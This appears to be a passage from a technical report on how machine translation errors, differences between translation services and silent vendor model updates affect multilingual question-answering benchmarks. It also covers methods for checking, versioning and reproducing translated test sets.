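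Human translators may also correct errors in the English source. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares human and machine translations of an English common-sense test, and reports separately on 89 items that the translators corrected. On these items, four open models averaged 56.5% in English, 73.0% in the human Estonian translation and 44.9% in the machine translation. Much of the 28-point gap between the translations must come from the corrections, because the models also scored higher on the human translation than on the English. The 89 items make up 5% of the set, enough to add 1.4 points to the accuracy apparently lost through machine translation. Translators producing a control should therefore leave source errors uncorrected, or mark the items they change so that the analysis can exclude them.

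The subset also has to be hard enough. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) uses questions from PISA, the international school test, which have official translations in 43 languages. The paper adds Google translations and tests models from two developers on both versions. The Claude models scored 92.3% on the official versions and 92.8% on Google's, and GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1%. Sapenov and Savelka conclude that good machine translation might often be adequate. They made 107,500 requests, but the test has only 25 questions, all multiple choice. The models got at least 95% of the reading questions right with either translation, so a translation error would have to be very bad to show up in the score.

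### Using two translators

Testing a model on two machine translations of each context avoids paying human translators. If the model answers correctly with only one, the other translation is a likely cause of the failure. If it fails with both, the cause is more likely to be the model, or a question that is also faulty in English.

This works only if the translators make different errors. Suppose one service damages 12% of 500 items and another damages 5%. If their errors are independent, both will damage the same item only 0.6% of the time, or about three items. But if the same difficult passages cause errors in both, the overlap could be as high as 25 items, all of which would be wrongly counted as weaknesses of the model. Some overlap is certain, since Azure and ChatGPT both translated the "American multiplication table" literally.

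*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* also uses several translations, but compares the numbers in them, which needs no model. This check found a Chinese problem about vacant apartments whose reference answer could not be reached from the Chinese text. A Chinese reviewer judged that the model had solved the problem it was given, although its answer was counted as wrong. The check catches only errors in numbers, and only if at least one translation has the correct number.

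*When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) proposes a stricter test that needs only one translator, which is given two English sentences with opposite meanings. If the two translations are identical, at least one is wrong, so the test needs no speaker of the language. But it misses any error that leaves the translations even slightly different.

### Translating back into the original language

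In a round trip, a service translates the English context into Finnish and back into English, and the model answers from the resulting text. Because the model never reads Finnish, any drop in performance compared with the original English should come from translation.

In the earlier worked example, the model scored 84% in English and 72.2% in Finnish, and translation errors damaged 12% of the items. If the return trip were perfect, the model would score 75.7% on the returned English. The control would attribute 8.3 points of the gap to translation and 3.5 to reading Finnish, close to the earlier split of 7.8 and 4. But if the return trip also damages 5% of the items that had been sound, the score falls to 72.7%, and the control attributes nearly the whole gap to translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a test in which models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, acknowledges that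 its score mixes the quality of the two directions.

Errors can also cancel out, as with Lihua's two Chinese names. If a service leaves "sawn timber" untranslated, the phrase comes back unchanged in the back-translation. The risk is greater when the same service translates in both directions, since it may undo its own mistakes. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test of whether models can be made to forget facts, used Google Translate for part of the translation and again to translate the result back for checking. No native speakers read the translations, and the paper lists awkward phrasing as a possible remaining problem.

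Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, are more optimistic about the method. They blame its poor reputation on early statistical systems, which could copy words through unchanged. They found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduce awkward wording on the way back instead of tidying it up. Across six models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings of the models in a public comparison. This is good evidence that round trips can rank translators, but little evidence about whether a particular Finnish document kept the sentence that a question depends on.

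### Putting the question and the context in the same language

When a model gets an English question with a Japanese document, some of the loss in accuracy may come from switching between languages. Lu and colleagues tested this by putting the instructions, question and documents all in the same language. Accuracy fell further, from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. They had expected the opposite, and concluded that the models follow instructions better in English and that their difficulty with other languages is intrinsic.

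The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The documents were the same in both versions, so errors in them can't explain the extra 5 or 6 points. But the new version also uses translated questions, and an error in a short question can easily change its meaning, as with the Grainger Market. The extra loss may therefore reflect both new translation errors and the effect of the language. Because the document errors are present in both versions, the comparison can't show how much of the original gap they caused.

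### Counting only items solved in the original language

Scoring only the items the model got right in English excludes those that are too hard for it in any language and those with faulty English originals. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score for questions that models answer from memory. Its 384 questions were written from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, then translated into the other 11. The *transfer score* is the share of questions answered correctly in another language out of those the model got right in the source language.

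Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 41.6% of the questions correctly in both languages and had a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o answered fewer correctly in both, 38.8%, but had a higher transfer score, 67.0%. Goldman and colleagues warn that a weak model could get a perfect transfer score by answering the same few easy questions in every language. Transfer scores are a poor way to rank models because each model's score is in effect based on a different set of questions.

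The same filter would not remove translation errors from a test set with translated contexts. If a model answers an item correctly in English, the item stays in even when its Finnish context is missing the answer. For this reason, Thellmann and colleagues' regression, which accounts for whether the model answered correctly in English, also needs translation errors to be marked separately.

Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly in English can create a gap between languages where there is none. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time in any language. The question stays in the test only if the English attempt succeeds, and the translated attempt then fails half the time. Questions the model gets right only in translation are dropped, so nothing offsets these failures. Testers can solve this problem by asking every question twice in English, selecting items by the first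 run and using the second as the baseline, so that chance failures lower the English and translated scores equally.

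## Differences between translation services, and unannounced changes within one

Two teams that translate the same English contexts with different services get different test sets, and a model will usually score differently on them. The same can happen when two teams use one service a year apart, because the vendor may have replaced the version in between. Researchers have measured the first effect several times but know much less about the second, partly because vendors often don't say when they change a model.

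### Google Translate on the XOR QA leaderboard

One of the largest recorded differences between two translators dates from 2021. The University of Washington's *XOR-TyDi* leaderboard ranks systems on the XOR QA data. In its first task, a system must find English paragraphs that answer a non-English question. The score is the percentage of questions whose answer appears in the first 5,000 tokens of the text the system selects.

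In April 2021 the organisers entered several systems that used DPR, a search program that turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. The score was 67.2 when Google Translate put the questions into English and 50.0 when the researchers' own model did. A multilingual DPR that took the questions untranslated scored 48.0, so the researchers' model added 2 points and Google Translate added 19.

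The difference also appeared in the answers. When the systems had to give a short answer in English, DPR's F1 was 32.9 with Google Translate and 20.5 with the in-house translator. When the answer had to be in the language of the question, the scores were 19.5 and 7.2, perhaps because a weak translator then introduces errors into both the question and the answer.

These systems translated the questions, not the test contexts. As with NoiseQA, errors in short questions do more harm than errors in contexts, so switching translators for a set of contexts should make a much smaller difference than 17 points.

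The organisers put every system that called an outside service in a separate table, for reference only. They acknowledged that these systems did well, but wanted entries whose experimental details everyone could understand. By October 2022, an IBM system that used no outside service had reached 74.7, higher than every entry that used Google Translate.

### Two Slovene translations of one test

Šmajdek, Zupanič and colleagues (2023) came closer to the problem of translated contexts in *Adapting an English Corpus and a Question Answering System for Slovene*. They translated SQuAD 2.0 twice, once with Google Cloud Translation and once with eTranslation, the European Commission's service. They translated the questions and answers as well as the contexts, so the test is not cross-lingual, and the models had to copy a span, so it does not test open generation. People also translated 30 of the contexts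 with their 285 questions.

The table shows F1 on those 285 questions for three models trained on the English SQuAD 2.0. CroSloEngual BERT is a model for Croatian, Slovene and English.

| Model | English original | Human translation | Google | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 85.5 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| CroSloEngual BERT | 75.5 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 60.8 |
| mBERT | 78.4 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 48.2 |

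For XLM-R, the language gap is 3.9 points with the human translation, 9.7 with Google's and 16.4 with eTranslation's. The eTranslation figure alone would make the model's performance in Slovene look far worse than it is. XLM-R was the strongest of the three models, and its performance also dropped the most when a machine translation replaced the human one, as the strongest model's did in Choenni and colleagues' comparison.

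With only 30 contexts, the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The full test has 11,680 questions and gives a firmer comparison of the two services. XLM-R scored 78.5 on Google's version and 74.8 on eTranslation's. Šmajdek and colleagues tested eleven trained versions of four models on both, and all eleven did better on Google's, by 2.4 to 4.6 points. They also tested a fifth model, RemBERT, but its reported Slovene scores are the same on the full and the small test, probably because of a copying mistake.

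Half of the 11,680 questions have no answer in the context, and a model gets these right by declining to answer. A translation error that deletes an answer can't hurt the score on these questions, so the gap between the two services' scores is probably larger on the answerable half.

Models trained on the same data ranked in the same order on both test sets, but the service used to translate the test set did affect which training data looked best. XLM-R trained on Google's Slovene beat XLM-R trained on eTranslation's by 1.8 points on Google's test set and lost by 0.1 on eTranslation's. The same familiarity effect appeared in the Spanish SQuAD translations, but it is weaker here, and CroSloEngual BERT did better with Google's training data on both test sets.

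Some of the errors are easy to trace. eTranslation translated "caving in", in a sentence about southern China fighting to the last, as *jamarstvo*, the Slovene word for exploring caves. It also changed a question about how many miles a trail would cover into one about kilometres. The model answered "35 km" from the context and lost the point because the reference answer was 22 miles. Google avoided both mistakes, but both services turned acres into hectares without changing the number, and both translated "plants" as vegetation in a question about generating electricity. Comparing two translations, as the previous section suggested, would not catch these shared errors.

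Šmajdek and colleagues conclude that machine-translated data is unsuitable for testing, but also that the quality of the translation service has only a minor impact. The second conclusion fits their training data better than their test data, where the choice of service changed every score by more than two points.

The difference is probably smaller for current services and widely spoken languages. GPT-4's accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between Plaza and colleagues' two Spanish translations, one from Azure and one from ChatGPT.

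### What a request specifies

A paper that reports using "Google Translate" names the vendor but may not identify the model. Google Cloud's *Translate text* offers a conventional neural translator (NMT), a translation language model (Translation LLM) and Gemini, Google's general language model. According to Google, the Translation LLM is much more likely than other translation models to rewrite a sentence so that it sounds natural. The choice of model therefore affects how closely a context follows the wording of its source, even when the translations contain no errors.

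The Translation LLM also covers far fewer languages than NMT. It covered 19 when Google wrote the page, and Google has added more since. A builder who uses the best model available for each language may translate into German with the LLM and into Wolof with NMT. Some of the gap between the German and Wolof scores would then come from using different translation models.

None of this shows which version of the model translated the text. The name that a customer sends for the Translation LLM ends in "translation-llm", with no number or date, and the response repeats it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* record that the model's quality improved on 16 May 2025, so the same name referred to a different model, or at least an altered one, after that day.

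Even less is documented for NMT. Google's sample request doesn't name a model, and the sample response contains only the translated text. Google says that NMT has "ongoing quality advancements", but its release notes from 2016 to February 2026 give a date for only one quality update, in October 2017. That update covered translation from English into French, German and Spanish, and from French into English. The lack of a release note is therefore poor evidence that the model stayed the same.

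Requesting a specific model does not guarantee that the service will use it. Google once let customers request PBMT, an older phrase-based system, but in August 2021 it removed PBMT and began using its neural system (NMT) for those requests. A script that requested PBMT would have kept running, but with translations from NMT.

#### DeepL: a goal instead of a model

DeepL does not let customers choose a model at all. They can use the `model_type` setting to ask for the best quality or the shortest wait, and DeepL picks the model it thinks suits the language pair and the request. The response identifies only the kind of model used. Document translation accepts the setting without an error, but the setting has no effect there. If a builder uploads contexts as files and reports `model_type=quality_optimized`, that setting did not affect the translations.

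The policy mattered in 2026, when DeepL retired its Classic model. Until then, Classic handled every request that asked for speed or left the setting out, because speed is the default. Between 27 May and 15 June, DeepL moved these requests in phases to a fast version of its newer Next-gen model, and it could not tell individual customers when they would be switched. Because of the phases, two teams sending the same request on the same day may have reached different models, and a team translating a long test set in those weeks may have ended up with contexts from both. On 30 June, DeepL also removed the menu that let website users pick a model.

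DeepL upgraded its Next-gen model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, and planned another upgrade for June. If a team had requested the best quality in March 2025 and again in April 2026 with the same code, the model would have changed three times between the two requests.

These dates come from a help article about the end of Classic, in which DeepL explains that it did not notify customers because this was "an upgrade, not a deprecation". It also reserves the right to "quietly change" the model behind a setting when it expects customers to benefit. DeepL keeps a detailed log for developers, with entries even for date ranges in usage reports, but doesn't mention any of the Next-gen upgrades there. In the entry for 17 June 2026, it says that the speed setting now works with all features, but not that the setting uses a different model.

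DeepL's policy is a problem for researchers, who need last year's model even if it was worse, though it makes sense for most of its customers, who want good translations and no maintenance.

#### Microsoft, Amazon and hosted language models

Requests to Microsoft's Azure Translator contain a date that is easy to mistake for a model version. The date identifies a version of the interface, meaning the format of requests and responses (Microsoft, *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)*, 2026). The translation still depends on the model behind the interface. Microsoft says the service uses neural translation by default, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as options. It lists new features and interface versions up to June 2026 but no updates to the neural model, and its catalogue entry for the whole service, *Azure Translator Text translation*, is labelled "Version: 1".

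Amazon changed how its translator applies glossaries, the lists of fixed translations that customers supply. AWS's *Amazon Translate enhances its custom terminology feature* (2023) announced on 30 June that the service would adapt a listed term to its sentence, for example by making it plural. Suppose a test-set builder lists *terva* as the Finnish for "tar". The old method would presumably have inserted *terva* everywhere, while a method that adapts terms can write *tervaa* where the grammar requires it. The result is better Finnish, but the same glossary now produces different output.

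Paying for a custom model doesn't permanently lock the version. According to Google Cloud's *AutoML Translation release notes* from 2019, customers' custom models ran on a platform that Google regularly upgraded, and customers had to retrain the models at least every 18 months to keep the translations consistent.

A hosted language model can give better control if the vendor offers fixed versions with their own names, called snapshots. Google's page gives `gemini-1.0-pro-002` as an example of a Gemini name, but its sample code uses `gemini-1.0-pro`, without the final number. A snapshot helps only while the vendor keeps it running. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), which used an OpenAI model to label errors in French translations, warns that OpenAI retires snapshots silently and that a rerun a few months later may give slightly different labels.

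#### How the text arrives

Two teams can also get different translations from the same model because they divide the text differently. The vendor may also change how its service divides text. In July 2024 Google's adaptive translation, which imitates sample translations supplied by the customer, began to translate whole paragraphs at once instead of sentence by sentence. That could help with errors like the two spellings of Lihua's name, but the output would differ from that of a month earlier.

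When a customer uses the Translation LLM with a file of sample translations, Google drops any output beyond 3,000 characters. Someone building a test set from whole Wikipedia articles would lose the end of most of them, including the answers to some questions.

Trivial changes to a sentence can greatly alter its translation. In tests reported in *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021), such changes led to major differences in 13% of translations by Transformer models, the type behind most current translators, and 18% of those by an older type. Newer models may be steadier, but if a builder cleans up the source text before retranslating it, other parts of the translation may change too.

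### How much translations change over time

The most systematic measurement comes from a group at the Russian Academy of Sciences. In *Instability of neural machine translation* (2020), Egorova, Zatsman and colleagues had Google translate the same 250 Russian text fragments into French every month for a year, ending by early 2020, which produced 3,000 translations. Language experts marked the errors in each translation, then labelled each series of 12 by whether and how its quality had changed. *The technique allowing for temporal estimation of machine translation instability* (2020) describes the labelling.

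The translations changed over the year but did not always improve. The group's *Indicator-based evaluation of machine translation instability* (2021) then compared the kinds of error from month to month. The experiment covers one language pair and a translator that is now at least six years old, but it shows that a service can change within months without necessarily improving.

An older and much smaller study suggests the same. In *Omission and other sins*, Lotz and Van Rensburg (2016) used Google Translate to translate two Afrikaans texts, one from lecture slides and one from a news report, into English. They did this each October from 2010 to 2013, when Google still used statistical translation. The translations seemed to improve until 2012, but some of the 2013 output had more errors than the year before. The lecture text had 8, 10, 9 and 12 mistranslations in the four years. That text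 was only 312 words long, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and one person marked the errors, with a colleague checking them.

Translations by general language models also change over time. Egorova, Zatsman and Romanenko (2023), in *Machine translation by ChatGPT*, applied the monthly study's method to ChatGPT and found that its translations of the same fragments changed, with some decline in quality.

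*When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026) studied how well language models translate the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, the daily journal of the Korean royal secretariat, into modern Korean. One of the models was a hosted version of Gemma 4, accessed through an alias, a name that stands for whatever the host is currently running. In the original run, the model returned translations of all 300 documents.

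Later, with identical code, settings and prompts, 185 of the 300 outputs were empty, and the average length had fallen from 244 characters to 34. The model had started to write out its reasoning before translating, which used up the 2,048-token limit. The host rejected every setting that might have switched the reasoning off. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens fixed most of the documents, but 34 still failed and did not finish within 500 seconds even with a limit of 32,768.

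Someone building a test set would notice 185 empty contexts, but the other 115 outputs are more worrying. If the average of 34 characters includes the empty contexts, the rest averaged only about 89 characters. Perhaps only the shortest documents came through, but some translations may also have stopped partway. A truncated context looks like a normal one, and when a model can't answer a question about the missing text, the model appears to be at fault.

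Bae and colleagues left this model out of a later replication because they could no longer rerun it reliably. Gemma's weights are public, so a team that ran its own copy would have avoided this problem. Users cannot run their own copies of DeepL or Google's NMT.

### New model, changed default or chance

When a second translation differs from the first, the main possible causes are that the vendor installed a new model, that it changed a default setting, or that the model's output varied randomly.

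Random choice is the easiest cause of variation to test for. A language model writes a translation one token at a time, often drawing each token at random from the likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token, but Google describes the results as only "mostly deterministic" and warns of small variations. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues see a benefit in random variation, since a sentence can have several good translations and a varied set of candidate translations offers better ones. In a test set, however, random variation means two runs on the same afternoon may damage different items.

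A change to a service's default settings can be mistaken for a new model. According to DeepL's log, since 30 September 2026 the service by default leaves placeholders in curly brackets, such as `{stars}`, untranslated in JSON files, a common format for storing test sets. It translated them before that date, so the same model can translate the same file differently in August and October. DeepL was more cautious when it rewrote its handling of XML and HTML tags in late 2025, requiring customers to request the new method.

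To separate the causes, a builder can translate a sample twice on the same day with every setting written out, and repeat this later. In an invented example, 12 of 200 sentences differ between the two runs on the first day, which is about the variation to expect from chance. Six months later, 70 differ from the first run, so the vendor must have changed something. If the builder left a setting out the first time, repeating the request with the old default written in shows whether a change to that default was responsible.

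This last step fails when the vendor has changed what the setting means. At DeepL, a customer who explicitly sets the old default now gets the new model. Bae and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because they could see that reasoning had begun but could not turn it off. The host may have replaced the model or only changed its configuration. A customer cannot tell which, but it makes no difference to the test set.

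Randomness probably doesn't explain the changes in the monthly French translations. Neural translators of that period normally looked for the most likely output rather than sampling at random, so the same model would have returned much the same text each month.

### The effect on question answering accuracy

No study seems to have measured how much an update to a translation service changes question answering accuracy. That would require translating a test set with the same service on two dates and testing a model on both versions. Egorova and colleagues counted translation errors, and Bae and colleagues checked whether people's names were translated correctly, but neither group asked a model questions about the translated texts.

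The differences between services suggest roughly how much an update could change scores. DeepL says that in its blind tests of April 2026, people preferred Next-gen to every competitor, while Classic lost to all but one. If these company-run tests are roughly right, the switch from Classic to Next-gen was as big a change as switching vendors. Switching vendors moved scores by 0.6 points for Spanish and by 2.4 to 4.6 for Slovene. An update of that size might therefore move scores by anything from a fraction of a point to about five points, and a routine upgrade would probably move them less. The invented retranslation earlier in the report, which raised a model's score by 4.55 points, is near the top of this range.

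The French results suggest that an update can also lower scores. In systems that translate during use, such as DPR with Google Translate, an update changes the system being tested. Repeating the 67.2 entry today would almost certainly test a different translator from the one Google ran in April 2021.

The experiment would be cheap for any test set, such as EU20, whose old translations and English source are both public. A team could send the English to DeepL again, translate a sample twice to measure chance variation, and test the same models on the old and new versions. At the Google price quoted earlier, retranslating 1,000 contexts of 1,000 characters each would cost about $20 per language.

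## Checking, releasing and reproducing a translated test set

Reproducing a result on a translated test set can mean three things. Rescoring means running a model on the same frozen translation and getting the same accuracy. Regeneration means sending the source text to the same service again and getting the same translation. Replicating the conclusion means translating the source text with another system and finding, for example, that the same model still scores highest on Finnish.

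### What survives a service update

Rescoring needs only the frozen files, so an update to the translation service can't affect it. Two teams can still get different scores from the same file if they split text into words differently. Barati and colleagues scored the same stored answers from three models with two programs. The old one split every answer at spaces, while the new one compared Chinese, Japanese and Thai character by character. Average F1 was about 3 points higher with the new program, but the gain was 22 to 26 points in Chinese, 24 to 29 in Japanese and 14 to 17 in Thai.

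*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. In the last two years of that period, nearly 40% of the papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier work, often without confirming that everyone had used the same data.

Regenerating a translated test set usually fails eventually, because vendors replace their models and seldom keep the old ones running. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) also note in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that a vendor's website and its programming interface may run different models. Regeneration is therefore a poor way to recover a lost test set, though it is a good way to measure how much a service has changed.

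Conclusions about a translation system may still hold after the system is updated, but they need to be retested. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Document-Level Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, compared translation systems in March 2023 and again in August. The figures changed slightly, but the conclusions stayed the same. Those conclusions were easy to reproduce, though, because the differences between systems were large. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated Chinese documents translated by GPT-4 at 3.0 and those translated by Google Translate at 1.7.

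Smaller differences between models may not hold when the translator changes. Yukhymenko and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in six languages, on their own translations of MMLU and on existing ones. The leading model depended on the translation in Ukrainian, Turkish and Bulgarian. In Ukrainian, Qwen led by 61.9% to 61.4% on the new translation and trailed by 59.9% to 60.3% on the old one. Chance may explain some of the reversals because the gaps are small, but these are real scores on two translations, so they are better evidence about rankings than the regression on EU20.

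### The two versions of XHotpotQA

Barati and colleagues translated XHotpotQA twice, first with GPT-4o mini (V1) and then with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (V2). They chose GPT-4o mini after a small trial in which three specialists assessed ten Persian examples and GPT-4o compared two examples in each of 23 languages.

The random selection of training questions in V1 cannot be recreated. The program translated each training question into all 24 languages, and a later script picked one of the 24 at random. Nobody set or stored a seed, the number that would let the script repeat its picks. The published files also lacked item IDs, so Barati and colleagues recovered them by matching the order of the items to HotpotQA. They have since published V1.1, which has a fixed selection of training items, the recovered IDs and the English source sentences. They state that this is not the original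 selection, so a model trained on V1.1 has seen different data from one trained on V1. The validation questions, which researchers use for testing, were unaffected because the files still show their languages.

To compare the versions, Barati and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.2 grade translations from 0 to 100 against the English. It graded 2,760 texts from each version: 80 paragraphs, 20 questions and 20 answers in each of 23 languages.

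| Type of text | V1 average | V2 average | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 90.91 | 94.47 | +3.56 (3.02 to 4.09) |
| Questions | 93.46 | 96.01 | +2.55 (1.37 to 3.73) |
| Answers | 95.47 | 94.18 | −1.29 (−3.38 to 0.77) |

The contexts improved from V1 to V2, and the share graded below 80 fell from 9.9% to 3.5%. The average grade for answers may not have changed, since the interval for the change includes zero, but the average for Thai answers fell by 30.70 points. Of the 20 Thai answers in the V2 sample, 12 were exact copies of the English, and their average grade was 48. Those 12 alone lower the Thai average by 31 points. None of the Thai answers in the V1 sample were copies.

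Copying is sometimes right, because many languages keep names such as FIFA in Latin letters. But a model that writes a name in Thai script gets a token F1 of zero if the reference answer is in Latin letters. The judge's instructions allowed for copied names, but the judge applied this exception unevenly across languages.

Greek got worse in all three categories. Although V2 used a newer translator, some of its paragraphs contained English words or garbled Greek ones. The overall average rose by 2.58 points, so a builder who looked only at that would have missed the decline in Greek.

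The comparison has other weaknesses. Barati and colleagues drew a new random language for every paragraph in V2, so the judge graded different texts in the two versions. They also had to replace a first batch of 240 answer grades because the program had given the judge the English question instead of the English answer. They report no question answering scores on V2, so it is unclear whether the conclusions from V1 would hold there.

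V2 is also incomplete, with 22,836 of the 23,066 items. The log of failed requests listed only three as unresolved, and Barati and colleagues found the other gaps by comparing the file with HotpotQA's list of IDs. The process that retried failed requests had stopped early, and later retries covered only the failures it had recorded.

Fifty of the 230 missing items had faults in HotpotQA itself, such as a blank sentence. One item listed sentence 902 of a five-sentence paragraph as evidence. The other 180 had sound sources but got lost. All but two of the missing items belong to the training data, so the test questions are nearly complete.

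Barati and colleagues now treat each new translator's output as a new version and never overwrite an earlier one. They want each version to keep the same source IDs and record its language assignments. If V2 had reused V1's languages, the judge could have graded both translations of the same paragraph in the same language, and anyone could have compared a model's results on the two versions item by item, as in the paired calculation earlier.

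### How far to trust automatic checks

The easiest checks rely on counting, which finds faults that are easy to repair but can't find a wrong word. In V1, 424 of the 73,700 validation paragraphs had a different number of sentences from their source, and 33 items contained a blank sentence. In nine cases, the sentence marked as evidence in HotpotQA had no counterpart in the shortened translation, and the script that prepared the models' input left it out without a warning. Barati and colleagues found a total of 439 faulty items, or 5.9%. Excluding these items changed F1 by at most 0.24 points for the four systems they rescored.

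Quality estimation programs such as COMET's reference-free version do assess meaning. But Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that these programs are biased towards the kinds of text they were trained on and can't detect whether a translated question still fits its answers. The scores also depend on the program and its setup, so a 0.85 from one program isn't comparable to a 0.85 from another.

Another problem arises when the program used to check a translation was also used to train the translator. Google's translation team used MetricX, a quality estimation program, as one of the rewards when it trained TranslateGemma, a family of open-weight translators described in *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). From English to German, the 27B model's MetricX error score was 1.19, compared with 1.63 for Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. But professional translators who marked errors by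 hand rated the two about the same, 2.3 for TranslateGemma and 2.2 for Gemma 3, where lower is better. The two tests used different texts, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, a test-set builder who checks TranslateGemma's output with MetricX should expect the scores to overstate its quality.

Round-trip similarity has the weaknesses described earlier, and Barati and colleagues consider it useful only for deciding which texts to look at first. It works better for that if the builder compares the texts sentence by sentence and reads the ones that match worst.

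Error marking, which highlights each wrong stretch of a translation, gives more detail. To test how well programs do this, Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark 225 items from EU20, 25 in each of nine languages. A program's mark counted as a match if its overlap with a professional's mark covered at least 80% of the shorter mark. Recall is the share of the professionals' marks the program matched.

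| Program | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors that the professionals marked. Its recall and F1 together imply that roughly three quarters of its marks matched the professionals', compared with about a quarter for xCOMET-XXL. So a GPT-5.2 mark is usually worth checking, but a text without marks may still contain errors. Its F1 also ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, and a builder can't know in advance where in that range a new language will fall.

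These figures may understate how well the programs perform. Only one professional marked each language, so nobody knows how closely two professionals would agree. The programs also often find the right place but mark different boundaries. On a separate set with planted errors of meaning, Mistral-Large's F1 was 0.34 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.60 when they could be off by up to three tokens on each side. The exact boundaries hardly matter to a test-set builder, who needs to know whether the item needs repair.

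Some marks also point to faults in the English. GPT-5.2 made 6% of its marks in places where it had separately found a problem in the source, compared with 8% for the professionals and 14% for Mistral-Large. These cases need a different repair, because a more faithful translation would still reproduce the fault.

Asking a language model for one overall grade or verdict is simpler than asking it to mark errors, but the Thai and Greek results show how much the average can hide. When a model compares several translations, its judgments are also biased toward some positions in the list.

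### Reviewing a sample by hand

Because the programs miss so much, the only reliable way to estimate the share of damaged items is to have bilingual reviewers check a sample. Barati and colleagues propose a design, not yet carried out, in which two such reviewers read each item and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers judge whole items instead of single sentences, because two fluent sentences can give the same person different names. They also classify each error as cosmetic, affecting only the scoring, changing the reasoning, or making the reference answer wrong.

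The experts' ratings of XBCP's translations did not include that last distinction. A reviewer who has the question and the reference answer can check whether the translation preserves the sentence containing the answer.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a reviewer reads 100 items and finds 12 damaged by translation errors, the same rate as in the earlier worked example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. If the reviewer finds none in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At the proofreading price quoted earlier, $0.04 a word, reviewing 200 contexts of 150 words would cost $1,200 per language.

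Programs can make the same budget go further. Suppose GPT-5.2 flags 100 of 500 items. Reviewers read 60 flagged items and find 27 damaged (45%), then read 60 of the others and find 2 damaged (3.3%). The estimate for the whole set weights each rate by the size of its group:

0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 3.3% = 11.7%.

Its margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with about 5.8 for reading 120 items picked at random from the whole set. The estimate doesn't rely on GPT-5.2 being right, because people check both groups. A less accurate program would only make the margin wider.

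### T-RANK: choosing among candidate translations

A builder can also put in the effort earlier, by generating several translations and keeping the best. In T-RANK, a method from Yukhymenko and colleagues, a language model translates the text several times at a high temperature, so that the versions differ, and a judge model ranks them from best to worst.

Judges tend to favour certain positions. They may also find a flaw in the first version and then look for only that flaw in the rest. T-RANK therefore repeats the ranking, moving each version along one place every time, until each has appeared once in every position. The judge then gets all the versions again and corrects the winner. Five versions take five calls to translate, five to rank and one to correct, for a total of 11.

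The judge still prefers some positions when the versions are rotated. In the Ukrainian translation of MMLU, versions in second position had an average rank of 2.06 and those in fifth position 3.93, whereas a neutral judge would give every position an average of about 3. But because each version takes each position once, a steady preference adds the same amount to every version's total and can't change which version wins. It can still make the judge less sensitive to real differences in quality.

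Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the T-RANK translations with those in Global-MMLU. In Ukrainian, it rated the T-RANK translation better for 62% of the 14,042 questions and Global-MMLU better for 14%, and rated the rest as ties. In Romanian, the figures were 60% and 19%. These margins are large, but they can't be attributed to the ranking alone, because Yukhymenko and colleagues also changed the translator from Google Translate to GPT-4o mini.

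The gains in accuracy are also smaller than they first appear. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that models scored higher on their translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. But they used T-RANK only for the Ukrainian, Slovak, Romanian and Bulgarian translations of MMLU, and made the others with the method that merges several versions into one.

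Four models gained an average of 1.2 points on the T-RANK translations of MMLU in both Ukrainian and Romanian. In Bulgarian, they scored 0.8 points lower than on an older translation that professionals had helped to make. Higher scores do not prove that a translation is better, because a translation that gives away answers also raises scores.

COMET scores are less favourable to T-RANK. On one standard set of short Ukrainian texts, the reference-free version gave T-RANK 0.899, a single plain translation 0.904 and merging 0.913. Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend merging for short, simple texts and T-RANK for test questions with a complicated structure, where they found that the judge noticed subtler errors. A context is usually a longer text without answer options, so neither recommendation fits it well, and they did not test either method on passages for question answering.

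### Translators that a builder can pin

A builder who uses an open-weight translator can regenerate the test set years later by keeping the weights and running the same model. The clearest example is TranslateGemma, which Google released in January 2026 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B) for 55 languages. Google trained it partly on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, generating 128 versions of each text and keeping the best according to a quality estimation program.

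Open weights help make a translation reproducible only if the builders run the model themselves. Barati and colleagues used a provider's copy of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, for V2 of XHotpotQA, and they can't establish exactly which version it was. Builders should download the weights and publish a checksum, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. They should also keep the software, hardware and settings the same, because small rounding differences can occasionally change a word in the translation.

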